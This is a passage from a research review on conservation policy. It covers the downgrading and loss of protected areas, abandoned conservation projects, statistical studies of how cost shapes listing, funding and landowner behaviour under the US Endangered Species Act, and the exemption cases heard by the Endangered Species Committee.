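The remaining benefit can still be large. *Protection Reduces Loss of Natural Land-Cover at Sites of Conservation Importance* reports that, among African sites important for birds, protected ones lost natural land cover less than half as fast as unprotected ones, after matching to reduce bias. *Role of protected areas in mitigating range loss and local extinctions* follows 483 mammal species from the 1970s to 2015. Species disappeared from continuously protected areas at half the rate of similar areas that were never protected, which suggests that lasting protection helps, at least for mammals.

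Siting bias also affects how to read the overall loss rate. If a tenth of all protected land has ever become valuable enough to tempt a government, a loss of 2.6% of the total would mean that about a quarter of this contested land lost its protection. If only a twentieth was ever contested, the share would be about half. Nobody has measured how much protected land has been contested worldwide, so the overall loss rate alone can't give a failure rate for parks under pressure.

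### Which parks lose protection

Symes and colleagues (2016) compared parks that lost protection with parks that kept it across the tropics and subtropics. According to a summary by Golden Kroner and colleagues, rollbacks were more likely in larger parks and in parks closer to population centres. Land near towns is usually worth more to farmers and builders, so the link with population centres fits the theory that competition for land drives the losses. Park size could matter for several reasons. A large park is more likely to contain something a company wants, it costs more to patrol, and a government can cut a piece off it and still have a park.

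The Brazilian studies add another possible predictor, the condition of the protected area itself. *Land-use and land-cover change shape the sustainability and impacts of protected areas* (Tesfaw and colleagues, 2018) examines Rondônia, a heavily deforested state in the western Amazon. In 2010 its governor abolished ten protected areas and weakened or shrank four more to make way for the Jirau hydroelectric dam. The paper treats such decisions as a bargain between people who want to develop land and people who want to conserve it. It measures how well each protected area had worked by comparing forest loss inside it with forest loss nearby.

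Parks that had done little to stop clearing were more likely to lose their status. Bertazzo, who interviewed two of the researchers for the environmental group Conservation International, reports that they concluded a protected area is significantly more likely to lose legal protection once people have started to deforest it. In the bargaining account, conservationists give up damaged parks first because those have the least left to protect.

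*What Drives the Erasure of Protected Areas?* (Keles and colleagues, 2020) covers the whole Brazilian Amazon and treats the opportunity cost of conservation as a source of pressure on existing parks. The literature review in *Protected Areas Under Threat* similarly concludes that the risk of rollback is concentrated where access and natural resources make protection costly, and that forest loss inside a park is likely to raise the risk of a later rollback. Of the studies reviewed, nine pointed to economic motives, eight to legal and institutional causes, six to social causes and five to politics.

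The effect of cost is hard to separate from the effect of earlier damage. Farmers clear forest in a park because the land is valuable to them, so a cleared park is often also expensive to protect. Clearing also leaves the park with less to conserve, which gives a government another reason to give it up. A park with valuable land and strict enforcement would help separate the two effects. If it kept its status, enforcement would seem to matter more than cost. The Rondônia study leans that way, since it concluded that parks that work better also keep their legal protection longer. But those parks may work well because their land is less attractive, and matching on roads and slopes removes only part of that difference.

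If the pattern in Rondônia is general, protected areas often lose their legal protection only after enforcement has failed. Settlers or loggers move in, officials fail to stop them, and years later a legislature redraws the boundaries to exclude the affected land. A count of legal changes would then include the failure late, or not at all if the legislature never acts.

Governments under the same pressure act differently depending on their institutions. The review in *Protected Areas Under Threat* links a lower risk of rollbacks to clear laws, courts that people can use, and local participation in decisions. Secure land rights for indigenous and local people tend to lead to narrower changes, such as permitting one activity instead of abolishing the whole park. In Ecuador's Cuyabeno reserve, more secure land rights reduced deforestation by 34%. These findings come mostly from case studies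 and a few countries, so they are better evidence that institutions can matter than of how much they matter.

Most of this research also compares different places, while the theory is about what happens to the same place when its opportunity cost rises. A park near a growing city differs from a remote one in many ways besides the price of its land. A direct test would follow many parks over time, record changes in the price of beef, gold or nearby land, and see whether rollbacks followed.

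### What happened to the forest afterwards

The effects of removing protection differ from place to place. Golden Kroner and colleagues report that shrinking and abolishing parks sped up forest loss and carbon emissions in Peru and peninsular Malaysia. Forest that Congress removed from Yosemite National Park is more fragmented today than forest that stayed in the park or that Congress later returned to it.

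In Rondônia, by contrast, Tesfaw and colleagues found that abolishing ineffective parks caused little or no additional deforestation. Mongabay's *Protected areas with deforestation more likely to lose status in Brazilian state* (2018) adds that researchers elsewhere in Brazil also found no rise in clearing after rollbacks. The contrasting results are compatible, because removing a protection has little effect if it was already failing to stop loggers and more effect if it was working.

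It is hard to tell whether removing protection causes forest loss because governments do not choose the land at random. If they remove protection from places where clearing has already begun, those places would probably have kept losing forest anyway. A researcher who simply compared them with the rest of the park would then mistake the existing trend for an effect of the change in law.

Researchers can compare trends instead, but the result may depend on whether they measure changes in percentage points or proportionally. Suppose the removed land lost 1% of its forest a year before removal and 2% after, while the remaining park went from 0.2% to 0.4% because timber prices rose. The removed land's rate rose by 0.8 percentage points more than the park's, but both rates doubled, so higher timber prices might explain the whole increase. The evidence is more convincing when both areas were losing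 forest at the same rate beforehand.

A study of three sanctuaries in Myanmar compared satellite maps from 2000 and 2020. In Pidaung and Pyin-Oo-Lwin, the landscape changed more on land removed from protection than on land still protected. Across Pidaung's original area, farmland grew from 42 to 694 hectares and the evergreen forest broke into smaller pieces, although total forest fell by only about 4%. At Pyin-Oo-Lwin, the government had made most of its cuts to the sanctuary's area before 1993, so neither map shows the land before those cuts.

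In Shwe-U-Daung, the third sanctuary, the two areas did not differ significantly. Almost all of the removed land had gone to the military, which kept local people out. The researchers suggest that villagers then put more pressure on the remaining sanctuary. An army that closes land for its own reasons may protect a forest about as well as a park does, but the closure may also harm neighbouring parks.

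### Whether new parks made up for the losses

A government that removes protection in one place can add it elsewhere, which might keep the total protected area the same. Golden Kroner and colleagues found that governments had offset only 5% of events in this way.

The National University of Singapore's *Inadequate compensation for lost or downgraded protected areas threatens global biodiversity* (2024) describes a study led by Roman Carrasco and Yan Yanyun, which examined 16 territories with rollbacks on land and four with rollbacks at sea from 2011 to 2020. Governments had created deliberate offsets in only three of the 16 land territories (19%) and one of the four marine ones (25%).

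The team then counted all new protected areas, whether or not anyone had meant them as compensation. By that generous measure, 63% of the land territories had made up the lost area. The other measures were worse:

| What the new protection had to restore | Share of affected land territories that managed it |
|---|---|
| Area | 63% |
| Coverage of sites important for biodiversity | 57% |
| Representation of different ecological regions | 38% |
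| Ranges of threatened mammals | 33% |
| Ranges of threatened birds | 31% |
| Ranges of threatened reptiles | 21% |
| Ranges of threatened amphibians | 20% |

Siting bias would produce this pattern, although the study did not test that explanation. A government that gives up a lowland forest for a dam and then protects a larger area of mountain ends up with more protected land, but the forest's frogs do not live on the mountain. The percentages are shares of territories, so Hawaii has the same weight as Brazil. The sample includes only places with known rollbacks.

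### Protections that stop without a decision

Counts of legal changes leave out protections that officials or communities stop carrying out. Pienkowski, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Conservation abandonment is a policy blind spot*, argue that nobody systematically tracks how long conservation projects last. They use "abandonment" to cover both abdication, where the people responsible stop acting on an agreement that remains in force on paper, and reversal, where someone formally weakens or ends the agreement, as in park rollbacks.

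In *Does Conservation Last*, Thomas Pienkowski describes an example of abdication that he found during his doctoral research in Uganda. Agreements for communities to help manage forests were still active on paper, but many residents did not know about them or did not realize they were still in force. Governments often keep counting such land towards conservation targets.

The most widely repeated claim, that a third of conservation projects fail within a few years, rests on narrow evidence. Down To Earth's *Conservation abandonment threatens global biodiversity goals, study warns* (2025) reports that experts estimated one-third of the community groups in nine national initiatives in southern and eastern Africa had eventually given up their management duties or reversed rules and boundaries. Matthew Clark, one of the lead researchers, told SBS News that the initiatives were in five countries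 and that the figure combines formal and informal abandonment.

The original estimate covered local groups within nine African programs, but later sources applied it to conservation projects in general. In the University of Sydney's *Global nature goals at risk as conservation projects quietly fail* (2025), Clark says of conservation programs that emerging evidence suggests "at least one third are abandoned just a few years after implementation". Mongabay's opinion article *When abandoned conservation projects are counted as progress, what are we protecting* (2025) gives the figure as "over one-third of conservation initiatives".

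Expert estimates also depend on who is asked. In a related survey of community conservation in the same region, Pienkowski, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing scaling bottlenecks in 10 community conservation initiatives*, contacted 242 specialists and received 84 replies. Government officials gave more favourable answers than academics on several questions. The researchers estimated a 12% chance that an official would say outside organizations were the driving force behind an initiative, against 48% for an academic. If officials and academics differ as much about whether groups are still active, an estimate of one-third could change considerably with the mix of experts surveyed.

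That survey also bears on cost, although it covered why communities do or do not join conservation programs rather than why they leave. Experts named lost access to cropland as a possible obstacle in six of the ten initiatives and confirmed it as a real one in three. They confirmed unequal decision-making as an obstacle more often, in five.

The evidence from Chile is firmer because it comes from records. Between 1998 and 2021, 22% of the exclusive fishing areas that the government had assigned to local communities were discontinued. That is a loss of about 1.1% a year if every area started in 1998, but many probably started later, which would make the true rate higher. The rate is at least eight times the rough rate for protected land. Fishing communities have to manage their areas themselves and can give them up when the catch no longer justifies the work, whereas a remote park can keep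 its legal status for decades even if nobody manages it.

Many of the failures have financial causes, but often the cause is lost funding rather than opportunity cost. The Comoros pay for their marine protected areas almost entirely with foreign donations, and work on a permanent fund for the areas stopped when a donor withdrew a planned $1.76 million. The United States cut $365 million from international conservation funding in 2025. A protection that needs yearly spending can therefore fail even if nobody wants to use the land or fish for something else.

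Pienkowski points out that some projects should end because they do not work, they harm people, or the threat has gone. He also describes a lasting project in Belize, where a conservation trust has worked with farmers who grow cacao under forest trees and sell it to an exporter for speciality chocolate. The scheme was still running nearly 15 years after he worked there, which he credits partly to its clear benefits for the farmers. They earn an income while the trees stay standing, so a higher price for chocolate could make the forest more worth keeping.

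## Statistical studies of cost under the US Endangered Species Act

The Endangered Species Act forbids officials to consider cost when they decide whether to list a species. The rule applies only to that decision, so cost can still affect how long a species waits for listing, how much the government spends on it afterwards, how agencies treat a dam or road in its habitat, and what landowners do before the species turns up on their land.

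### Waiting to be listed

In the early 1990s the Fish and Wildlife Service kept a pool of species that might need protection. Once it had enough evidence on a species, it moved that species to "Category 1", meaning it planned to propose a listing. It then published the proposal, took public comments and announced a final decision. In *Delay on the Path to the Endangered Species List* (1997), the economist Amy Ando followed 371 species that entered Category 1 and 563 that the Service proposed between 1990 and 1994.

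The Service listed nearly every proposed species on which it reached a decision. By the end of 1994 it had listed 406 of the 563 proposed species, withdrawn six and not yet decided on 151. Decisions took from five months to more than three years. Opponents therefore had little hope of keeping a proposed species off the list, but they could hope to delay its listing. Delay can be worth money, because a timber company that gains two years can cut trees that it might otherwise have to leave standing.

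Ando estimated the chance that a species would move to the next stage at each point in its wait, then compared species that had public support with species that faced opposition. Because she could not observe lobbying in Congress, she recorded whether a local legislator sat on a subcommittee in charge of the Act and how that legislator voted on environmental issues.

| Circumstance | Stage | Change in expected wait | Estimate ÷ standard error |
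|---|---|---|---|
| Petition supporting the listing | Category 1 | 1.2 years shorter | 1.8 |
| Pro-environment legislator on the subcommittee | Category 1 | 2.6 years shorter | 4.3 |
| Pro-land-use legislator on the subcommittee | Category 1 | 1.1 years longer | 1.8 |
| One opposing comment | After proposal | 14 weeks longer | 4.0 |
| One public hearing | After proposal | 6 weeks longer | 1.7 |

Values above 2 in the last column rarely arise by chance, so the effects of friendly legislators and opposing comments are the best established. The estimates for petitions, hearings and hostile legislators are less certain. The figures in years also rely on extrapolation, because about a quarter of species were still in Category 1 after six years, the longest wait in the data.

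The Service sent 26 of the 371 Category 1 species back to an earlier stage, and a species became more likely to be sent back the longer it waited. A petition cut the estimated chance of this by 37%.

Ando measured pressure, which only partly reflects cost. An opposing comment might come from a rancher who expects to lose grazing land, or from a biologist who doubts that the animal is a separate species. Plants offer a rough check on the role of cost, because the Act restricts private landowners much less over plants than over animals. If cost alone caused delay, plants should have moved through the listing process faster. Ando found no reliable difference, though her estimate for plants was imprecise. She also warned that the results apply only to the years she studied, when most well-loved species were already listed.

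*Taxa, petitioning agency, and lawsuits affect time spent awaiting listing*, a study led by the biologist Emily Puckett, found that the Service listed more species in years when its listing budget was larger. Policy, which tended to change with the president, also had an effect after allowing for the budget. According to the Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group that often petitions and sues for listings, the same study found that lawsuits hastened protection and that vertebrates moved faster than plants or invertebrates. Ando found no such preference, but she studied only the later stages of the process over five years, and the preference may operate earlier.

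The Act allows about two years between a petition and protection. Eberhard, Wilcove and Dobson (2022), in *Too few, too late*, found a median wait of 5.9 years for species petitioned in the 1990s, 9.1 years for those petitioned from 2000 to 2009, and 3.0 years for those petitioned from 2010 to 2020. The shorter wait in the last period probably reflects which species were counted. The figure rests on 26 petitions, although a single petition in 2010 covered 404 species, and it seems to include only species that the Fish and Wildlife Service has already listed, so those still waiting can't lengthen the median.

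The Center for Biological Diversity filed that 2010 petition, for freshwater and wetland species in the southeastern states. The Service agreed that 374 of them deserved a closer look. Fifteen years later it had listed 51, refused 71 and reached no decision on 159. The Center had withdrawn another 139 after biologists found more populations, revised the classification or judged the threats to be smaller. (These figures add up to 420, so some species must appear twice.)

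The Center's staff have now applied the same method to the whole country. In *How many species in the United States warrant consideration*, Greenwald, Kemppinen and colleagues (2026) started with species that the scientific organization NatureServe classes as imperiled. They looked for documented threats and dropped species whose threats were minor, very local or unknown. That left 2,204 species, compared with 1,682 now on the list. Habitat destruction threatens 92% of the 2,204.

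An estimated 2,204 species would pass the Service's first test, which asks whether a reasonable person would think that a listing may be justified, but many would fail later. If about 260 of the 2010 species have reached a final decision, the Service listed roughly one in five of those, and the same share of 2,204 would be about 430. Other estimates are far higher. *Species recovery in the United States*, a review of the Act's record, says that at least ten times as many species probably qualify as are listed. The estimates differ so much partly because most imperiled species have too little information on file for anyone to assess the threats to them.

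The Service has listed about 32 species a year since 1973. At that rate, 430 listings would take 13 years and 2,204 would take 69. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Study* (2026), a press release, reports that Congress has cut the yearly budget for listing decisions from $22 million to $14 million and that the current backlog is more than 400 species. This cut delays listings whether the species are cheap or expensive to protect, so it does not show that Congress was reacting to the cost of any particular listing.

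Official records do not always show such a queue. Greenwald and colleagues note that the Service's list of "warranted but precluded" species now has only 16 entries, all outside the United States. Most of the American species in the queue are waiting at an earlier step, for a ruling on whether they qualify.

### Which species get the money

Listing a species triggers legal prohibitions but doesn't fund work such as removing invasive weeds or restoring wetlands. The government decides each year how much to spend on each species, and the law gives it much more freedom over spending than over listing.

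Metrick and Weitzman's *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation* (1996) compared how well "scientific" traits, such as degree of endangerment and taxonomic uniqueness, and "visceral" traits, such as body size and being a "higher form of life", explain government decisions about preserving endangered species. The visceral traits had much more influence. In a 1994 paper for the World Bank, Metrick and Weitzman wrote that the bald eagle, the Florida scrub jay and the grizzly bear attracted a lot of attention despite facing relatively little danger, while toads, eels and all plants received little attention.

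The Environmental Defense Fund's *Half Of U.S. Endangered And Threatened Species Showed Stable Or Improving Trend*, which covers 1988 to 2002, reports that about 275 species, a quarter of those examined, each received less than $1,000 a year in funding.

Differences in spending between species may partly reflect the cost of protecting them rather than how much the public cares about them. A grizzly bear needs a great deal of land and gets into conflicts with ranchers, so protecting one costs more than protecting a mussel. Spending data also leave out species that were never listed. If appealing animals are more likely to be listed, a study of spending on listed species starts with a sample already skewed toward them. Jonathan Borck, who re-estimated Metrick and Weitzman's models with fuller data, treated this as a problem of sample selection.

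Ferraro, McIntosh and Ospina (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Listing under the U.S. Endangered Species Act*, applied the matching method of the park studies to listing, pairing listed species with similar unlisted ones to estimate how the listed species would have fared without the Act. Listed species with substantial government funding tended to improve, but listing without such funding harmed recovery on average.

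One possible explanation is that listing gives landowners a reason to get rid of habitat, and that without money nobody makes up for the damage. Another is that the matching missed a difference between listed and unlisted species. If the Service tends to list species that have just begun to collapse, they would do worse than their unlisted pairs regardless of the law's effect. The benefit of funding is uncertain for a similar reason, since officials may prefer to spend on species likely to recover.

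Gibbs and Currie (2012), in *Protecting Endangered Species*, reached a more discouraging conclusion about funding. Using the government's status reports to Congress from 1988 to 2006, which covered 1,179 species, they found that recovery was at best very weakly related to funding, recovery plans or critical habitat. Unlike Ferraro and colleagues, they compared listed species with one another, so their results can't show the effect of listing itself. Their method could also understate the effect of funding if the government spends most on the species that are hardest to recover. Funding was not assigned at random in either study, so the size of its effect remains uncertain.

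Species are usually so rare by the time they are listed that recovery is hard in any case. Wilcove and colleagues found in 1993 that the median vertebrate had 1,075 individuals left when the Service listed it, and the median plant fewer than 120. Eberhard and colleagues repeated the analysis for 1992–2020 and found no significant change in population size, even though they took the highest figure whenever a source gave a range. Over a third of the species had no usable count. Eberhard and colleagues suspect that most of these populations had shrunk long before listing, so the small numbers mainly reflect old losses.

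The number of listed species more than quadrupled between 1985 and 2020, while inflation-adjusted funding for managing them fell by nearly 50% per species. Eberhard and colleagues attribute the low number of recoveries, 54 in 48 years, to the combination of late listing and low funding. Their data have no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of this combination from that of other causes. Still, a plant species with only 120 individuals left is vulnerable if it goes unmanaged for a year.

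### Federal projects

The Act is most likely to stop a project during consultation. Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li, of the conservation group Defenders of Wildlife, examined all 88,290 consultations that the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded from January 2008 to April 2015. In *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision* (2015), they reported that the Service's findings had not stopped or extensively changed any project.

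Endangered Species Law and Policy's *Widely Divergent Views of Section 7 Consultation Described in PNAS Articles* reports 81,461 informal consultations, with a median length of 13 days, and 6,829 formal ones, with a median of 62 days. Only two consultations led to a jeopardy finding. Truthdig's *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service Does Very Little* says one concerned a plan to drop fire retardant and the other a plan to divert water from the San Francisco Bay Delta.

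These are complete counts, so sampling error isn't a concern. The uncertainty comes from what counts as an "extensive" change. High Country News explains that protecting the Delta smelt, a small fish, has at times meant less irrigation water for farmers in the Delta. Farmers who lost water would probably say that the water project had changed extensively. After the jeopardy finding in 2008, farmers and California Republicans accused the government of creating a drought.

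Li gave a favourable reading of the record in testimony to Congress. With rare exceptions, Li said, agencies had finished consultations in reasonable time by adopting conservation measures that were economically and technologically feasible. On this view, the Act seldom stops projects, because cheap changes such as moving a road or avoiding work in the nesting season usually solve the problem.

The other explanation would be that the Service has stopped resisting projects. Li also raised this possibility, and Common Dreams (2015) quotes him as saying that the Service had "virtually ceased" finding that projects threaten a species' survival. A tally from 1991 counted 350 of these "jeopardy" findings in 73,560 consultations. At that rate, the Service would have made about 420 in the later period, but it made two.

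The drop is consistent with two explanations. Agencies may have learned from early disputes which designs would pass, so that fewer dangerous projects reached the Service, or the Service may have become reluctant to say no. Listed species should hold steady near approved projects if the measures worked, but small losses would add up if the Service was giving way. A hundred projects that each removed 0.5% of a habitat's remaining area would leave only about 61% of the habitat, though none would look dangerous alone. Researchers can't distinguish the two explanations by counting outcomes and durations.

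Consultations by the National Marine Fisheries Service suggest that agencies don't always propose harmless projects. Evans, Malcom and Li (2019), in *Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection*, studied the Service's 24,893 consultations from 2000 to 2017. The agency proposing the project and the Service agreed on the likely effects in 79% of cases. When they disagreed, the proposing agency underestimated the harm 71% of the time. In 22 consultations, the proposing agency expected no harm, but the Service concluded that the project would jeopardize a species.

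Those 22 cases alone are about 0.09% of the marine consultations, about 40 times the share of jeopardy findings at the Fish and Wildlife Service. Marine species may face more dangerous projects, but the comparison shows that the same law can produce refusals far more often than it did on land from 2008 to 2015.

Critics of the Act also dispute the favourable reading. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates for property owners, replied that a lack of stopped projects doesn't prove the Act isn't burdensome. This is a fair point, because a developer who gives up before consultation, or agrees to an expensive redesign, never appears as a stopped project. Counting stopped projects therefore misses both the law's cost to developers and the harm it permits to species. The very few projects that are stopped can go to the Endangered Species Committee.

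### Private land

Where no federal agency is involved, landowners mainly face the ban on take, which depends on whether the animal is present. An owner whose forest would suit a listed bird can legally cut the trees before any bird arrives.

The red-cockaded woodpecker gave landowners in the American South a strong reason to cut their pines early. It nests in old pines, usually more than 70 years old, and feeds among trees as young as 30. Under federal guidelines from 1985, a landowner had to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony. Estimates of the lost timber income ranged from $30,000 to $200,000 per colony. In one well-known case, Ben Cone, a North Carolina landowner, lowered the age at which he cut his pines from 80 years to 40.

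Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, tested whether Cone was typical. They used 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina that surveyors visited in 1984 and 1990. They compared plots with many woodpecker colonies nearby to plots with few, allowing for tree age and type, timber value, site quality and whether a timber company controlled the plot.

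A 50-year-old stand had an estimated 44.1% chance of being cut during those six years if there were no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9% chance if there were 171. Owners near many colonies also cut about three years earlier on average. Lueck and Michael think it more likely that a few owners made large changes than that every owner cut slightly earlier, since one owner in ten switching from a 70-year cutting cycle to a 40-year one would produce the same average.

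Lueck and Michael found an increase in cutting, but their estimate is imprecise. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, the true increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 13 percentage points. The estimate for colonies within five miles, where the risk to an owner should be highest, was not statistically significant. Lueck and Michael suggest that the law may already have barred some of those owners from cutting.

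Most of the plots with many woodpeckers nearby were in one region, the Sandhills, so anything else that encouraged early cutting there could look like an effect of the Act. The study used the same timber prices for the whole coastal plain and did not adjust for distance to mills.

Lueck and Michael estimated that early cutting removed between 5,090 and 15,144 acres of suitable forest in six years. Under ideal conditions that land could have supported 25 to 76 woodpecker colonies, a large number compared with the 84 on private land in the Sandhills in the early 1980s. The real loss was probably smaller, because the acres were scattered and a colony needs a large connected area. They also could not estimate how much forest the Act saved by stopping owners who already had woodpeckers from cutting, so the net effect on the bird could have been positive or negative.

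Other studies support the general idea but differ on who responds. An earlier paper, *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (Michael, 1998), found that industrial forest owners responded to the risk of woodpeckers but other private owners did not, which would make Cone an exception. *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) found that the prospect of habitat rules sped up land development by about a year. Parcels inside the habitat also lost value when the government published its map.

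If rules like these imposed heavy costs widely, affected land should sell for less, since buyers would pay less for a plot they can't build on. Developers certainly expect costs, and Resources' *The Impact of the Endangered Species Act on Property Values* mentions hundreds of lawsuits they have brought against US agencies. To measure the effect, *The Cost of Species Protection* (Frank, Auffhammer and colleagues, 2025) combines records of species protections, land sales and building permits in the largest such collection so far.

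Frank and colleagues found no evidence that the Act affected the number of building permits, though they found suggestive evidence that permits took longer. Effects on land values varied by species and place, but the number of parcels that might have lost value was extremely small, and the researchers concluded that the overall effect through land markets was probably minor. They could not rule out large effects in a few places where land is scarce and local rules add to the federal ones.

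Land prices are an incomplete measure of cost because they leave out what a timber owner gives up on land that never comes up for sale. Officials can also exclude expensive areas from critical habitat, so a small effect of designation on prices could mean either that protection generally costs little or that the government mostly protected land where costs were low.

### Where the studies agree and conflict

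In these studies, the effects of cost were slower listing, uneven and shrinking funds, and landowners removing habitat before the law protected it. None of the studies found officials openly rejecting species because of their cost. Agencies and developers may also negotiate over costs during consultation, but the consultation data are too limited to show whether they do.

The woodpecker study and the land market study seem to conflict, because landowners would have little reason to cut their forests to avoid protection if it cost them so little. Scale may explain part of the difference, since a few thousand acres in one state can matter a great deal to a bird but have little effect on the results from a large set of land sales. Avoidance could also keep prices up. Clearing the old pines destroys the habitat but frees the land from the Act's restrictions, so a buyer has no reason to pay less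 for it.

Landowners feared the Act even though seven years of federal consultations stopped no projects. In these reviews, officials look for low-cost ways to let a project proceed, but an owner who needs no federal permit doesn't go through them. Before the government made other arrangements widely available, such an owner faced a ban that left perhaps 200 acres of trees unsellable.

Some of the most useful evidence comes from the 1990s, when the government lowered the cost of the woodpecker rules. In 1992 the Service drafted guidance that cut the required acreage roughly in half. In 1995 it introduced "safe harbor" agreements, under which an owner maintains the number of woodpeckers already on the land and remains free to cut trees that additional birds move into. Lueck and Michael (2004) found early cutting in data from the 1980s and little evidence of it in the 1990s. In national forests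 in the Pacific Northwest, where the government owns the trees, the Act reduced logging.

The timing fits the idea that owners respond to cost, although timber markets also changed between the two decades. The evidence also concerns a cost that fell, and no study in this group followed the same protection while its cost rose. Safe harbor agreements depend on the ban having some force. News From The States reports a warning that owners would no longer need the agreements if the government stopped treating habitat destruction as harm, and the government deleted that definition in 2026.

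## The four cases put to the US committee that can exempt projects

For its first five years, the Endangered Species Act allowed no exemptions from its ban on federal agencies jeopardizing a listed species. An agency had to redesign or abandon any project that would wipe out a species, however much it had already spent. In 1978 the Supreme Court applied that rule to a nearly finished dam, and within five months Congress created the Endangered Species Committee, which can exempt projects from the ban.

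The Committee has voted on four exemption requests. Three, for two dams and a set of timber sales, came in its first fourteen years. The fourth, in 2026, covered the whole federal oil and gas program in the Gulf of Mexico.

### A dam and a three-inch fish

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, began building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River in 1967. In 1973 the biologist David Etnier discovered the snail darter, a fish about three inches long, in the stretch of river that the dam would flood. The Fish and Wildlife Service listed it as endangered in 1975, and opponents of the dam sued.

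In *TVA v. Hill* the Supreme Court ruled six to three to protect the fish, although Congress had already spent more than $100 million on the dam and had kept funding it after the fish was listed. Chief Justice Warren Burger conceded that the result might look odd, but concluded that Congress had meant to halt extinction "whatever the cost" and that judges had no authority to weigh the fish against the dam.

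Congress amended the Act to let a panel of senior officials grant exemptions case by case, rather than repealing the ban on jeopardy or exempting only the Tellico dam. It also gave the panel a deadline for deciding on Tellico. According to Kranz (2026), in *When National Security Meets Endangered Species*, the dam would have received an automatic exemption if the panel had missed that deadline.

### Two routes to an exemption

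The Committee's six federal members are the secretaries of the Interior, Agriculture and the Army, the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, and the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The president also appoints a representative from each affected state, and these representatives share a single vote. An ordinary exemption needs five of the seven votes.

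Under Section 7(h) of the Act, the ordinary route, the Committee can grant an exemption only if it finds that:

- the project has no reasonable and prudent alternative;
- its benefits clearly outweigh those of other courses of action that would conserve the species, and it is in the public interest;
- it matters to a region or to the nation;
- nobody has made an irreversible commitment of resources that the Act forbids, such as building ahead to rule out the alternatives.

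The Committee compares the project with the best alternative, and the project must be clearly better, so the Committee never has to put a price on a species. In economists' terms, this is a safe minimum standard with a narrow exception. A power company can't get an exemption by showing that its dam is worth more than a fish if a smaller dam or a different site would supply most of the electricity.

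Under Section 7(j), which dates from the same law, the Committee must also grant an exemption, "notwithstanding any other provision" of the Act, if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security.

| | Ordinary route, Section 7(h) | National-security route, Section 7(j) |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The agency, a state governor or a permit applicant | The Secretary of Defense |
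| What someone must show | The four conditions above | The Secretary's finding |
| Hearing before a judge | Yes | None in 2026, and critics say the Act requires one |
| Can members refuse? | Yes | No, if the Secretary makes the finding |
| Measures to limit the harm | Required | In dispute |

Nobody had used Section 7(j) before 2026, so no court had settled how it worked. Kranz describes one reading in which the ordinary steps still apply, from a finished consultation to a public hearing, and the Secretary's finding only guarantees the exemption. In 2026 the Committee interpreted the finding as replacing those steps.

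### Tellico: refused, then overridden

The Committee took up Tellico in January 1979 and unanimously refused the exemption. Its staff estimated that finishing and running the project would cost about $7.2 million a year, excluding money already spent, and would bring about $6.5 million a year in benefits. Charles Schultze, the economist on the panel, said the project was 95% complete and still not worth finishing. Cecil Andrus, the Interior Secretary, said he hated to see the snail darter get the credit for stopping such a badly conceived project.

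The staff's figures show that the dam would have lost about $700,000 a year even if the river had held no rare fish, so the Committee did not have to choose between the fish and a valuable dam. The case is therefore little evidence of what the members would have done with a profitable one.

Congress overrode the refusal the same year. The dam's supporters added an exemption to an energy and water spending bill, and the House adopted it in under a minute without anyone reading it aloud. President Carter signed the bill in September 1979, fifteen months after the Supreme Court's ruling, and the reservoir filled that winter. The dam's backers in Congress either wanted it for reasons that the staff's figures did not capture or did not care about those figures. Harstad's model of governments and lobbies allows for this, since a lobby gains from a project whose costs fall on taxpayers elsewhere.

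The snail darter survived. Biologists had moved several hundred to another river before the dam's gates closed, and in 1980 searchers began to find other wild populations. The Fish and Wildlife Service reclassified the fish as threatened in 1984 and took it off the list in 2022. But when Congress overrode the Committee, the best information was that the dam would destroy the only natural population.

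In 2025 a team that included the Yale ichthyologist Thomas Near questioned whether the snail darter was ever a separate species. Their genetic and anatomical comparison placed it in the same species as the stargazing darter, which was already known from farther west. Zygmunt Plater, the law professor who had argued for the fish at the Supreme Court, objected that Near tends to lump similar fish together. If Near is right, the Act might still have covered the snail darter, because it protects distinct populations of vertebrates as well as whole species, but the government would have needed a different and perhaps weaker case for listing it.

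### Grayrocks: granted at a price

The Committee decided the Grayrocks Dam case in the same month as Tellico. The dam, on the Laramie River in Wyoming, would store cooling water for a coal-fired power plant. The Laramie feeds the Platte system, and migrating whooping cranes rest on the Platte in Nebraska. The Fish and Wildlife Service concluded that taking the water would jeopardize the cranes, whose one wild migrating flock had only about 75 birds.

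The parties had largely settled the dispute before the Committee met. Nebraska and conservation groups had sued, and in late 1978 the power companies agreed to limit their water use and pay $7.5 million into a trust to maintain crane habitat along the Platte. The Committee unanimously granted the exemption on the condition that the companies meet those terms. The power project cost about $1.6 billion, so the payment added less than half of one percent to its cost.

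The flock has since grown to more than 500 birds. The trust's work on the Platte may have helped, but the cranes also had protected wintering grounds in Texas and a long-standing ban on hunting. Nobody knows how they would have fared without the settlement. Grayrocks is the only exemption under the ordinary test that anyone has carried out.

### Oregon, 1992: thirteen timber sales

The northern spotted owl nests in old forests in the Pacific Northwest, and the government listed it as threatened in 1990. That year the Bureau of Land Management, which owns much of the forest in western Oregon, proposed a program of timber sales. The Fish and Wildlife Service found that 52 of the sales would jeopardize the owl. The bureau asked for exemptions for 44 of them.

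Kranz reports that the Interior Secretary judged 31 of the 44 unsuitable for an exemption. In May 1992, after more than seven months of notices and hearings, the Committee voted five to two to exempt the other 13, which covered about 1,700 acres. One more vote against would have defeated the request. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency and Oregon's representative voted no.

Environmental groups challenged the decision in the federal appeals court for the western states. They cited press reports that White House officials had privately pressed Committee members to vote for the exemption, and they asked to see the evidence. In 1993 the court agreed that the law barred such private contacts, because the public's right to attend meetings and read the records would mean little if members based their decisions on secret conversations. It ordered a hearing to establish who had said what.

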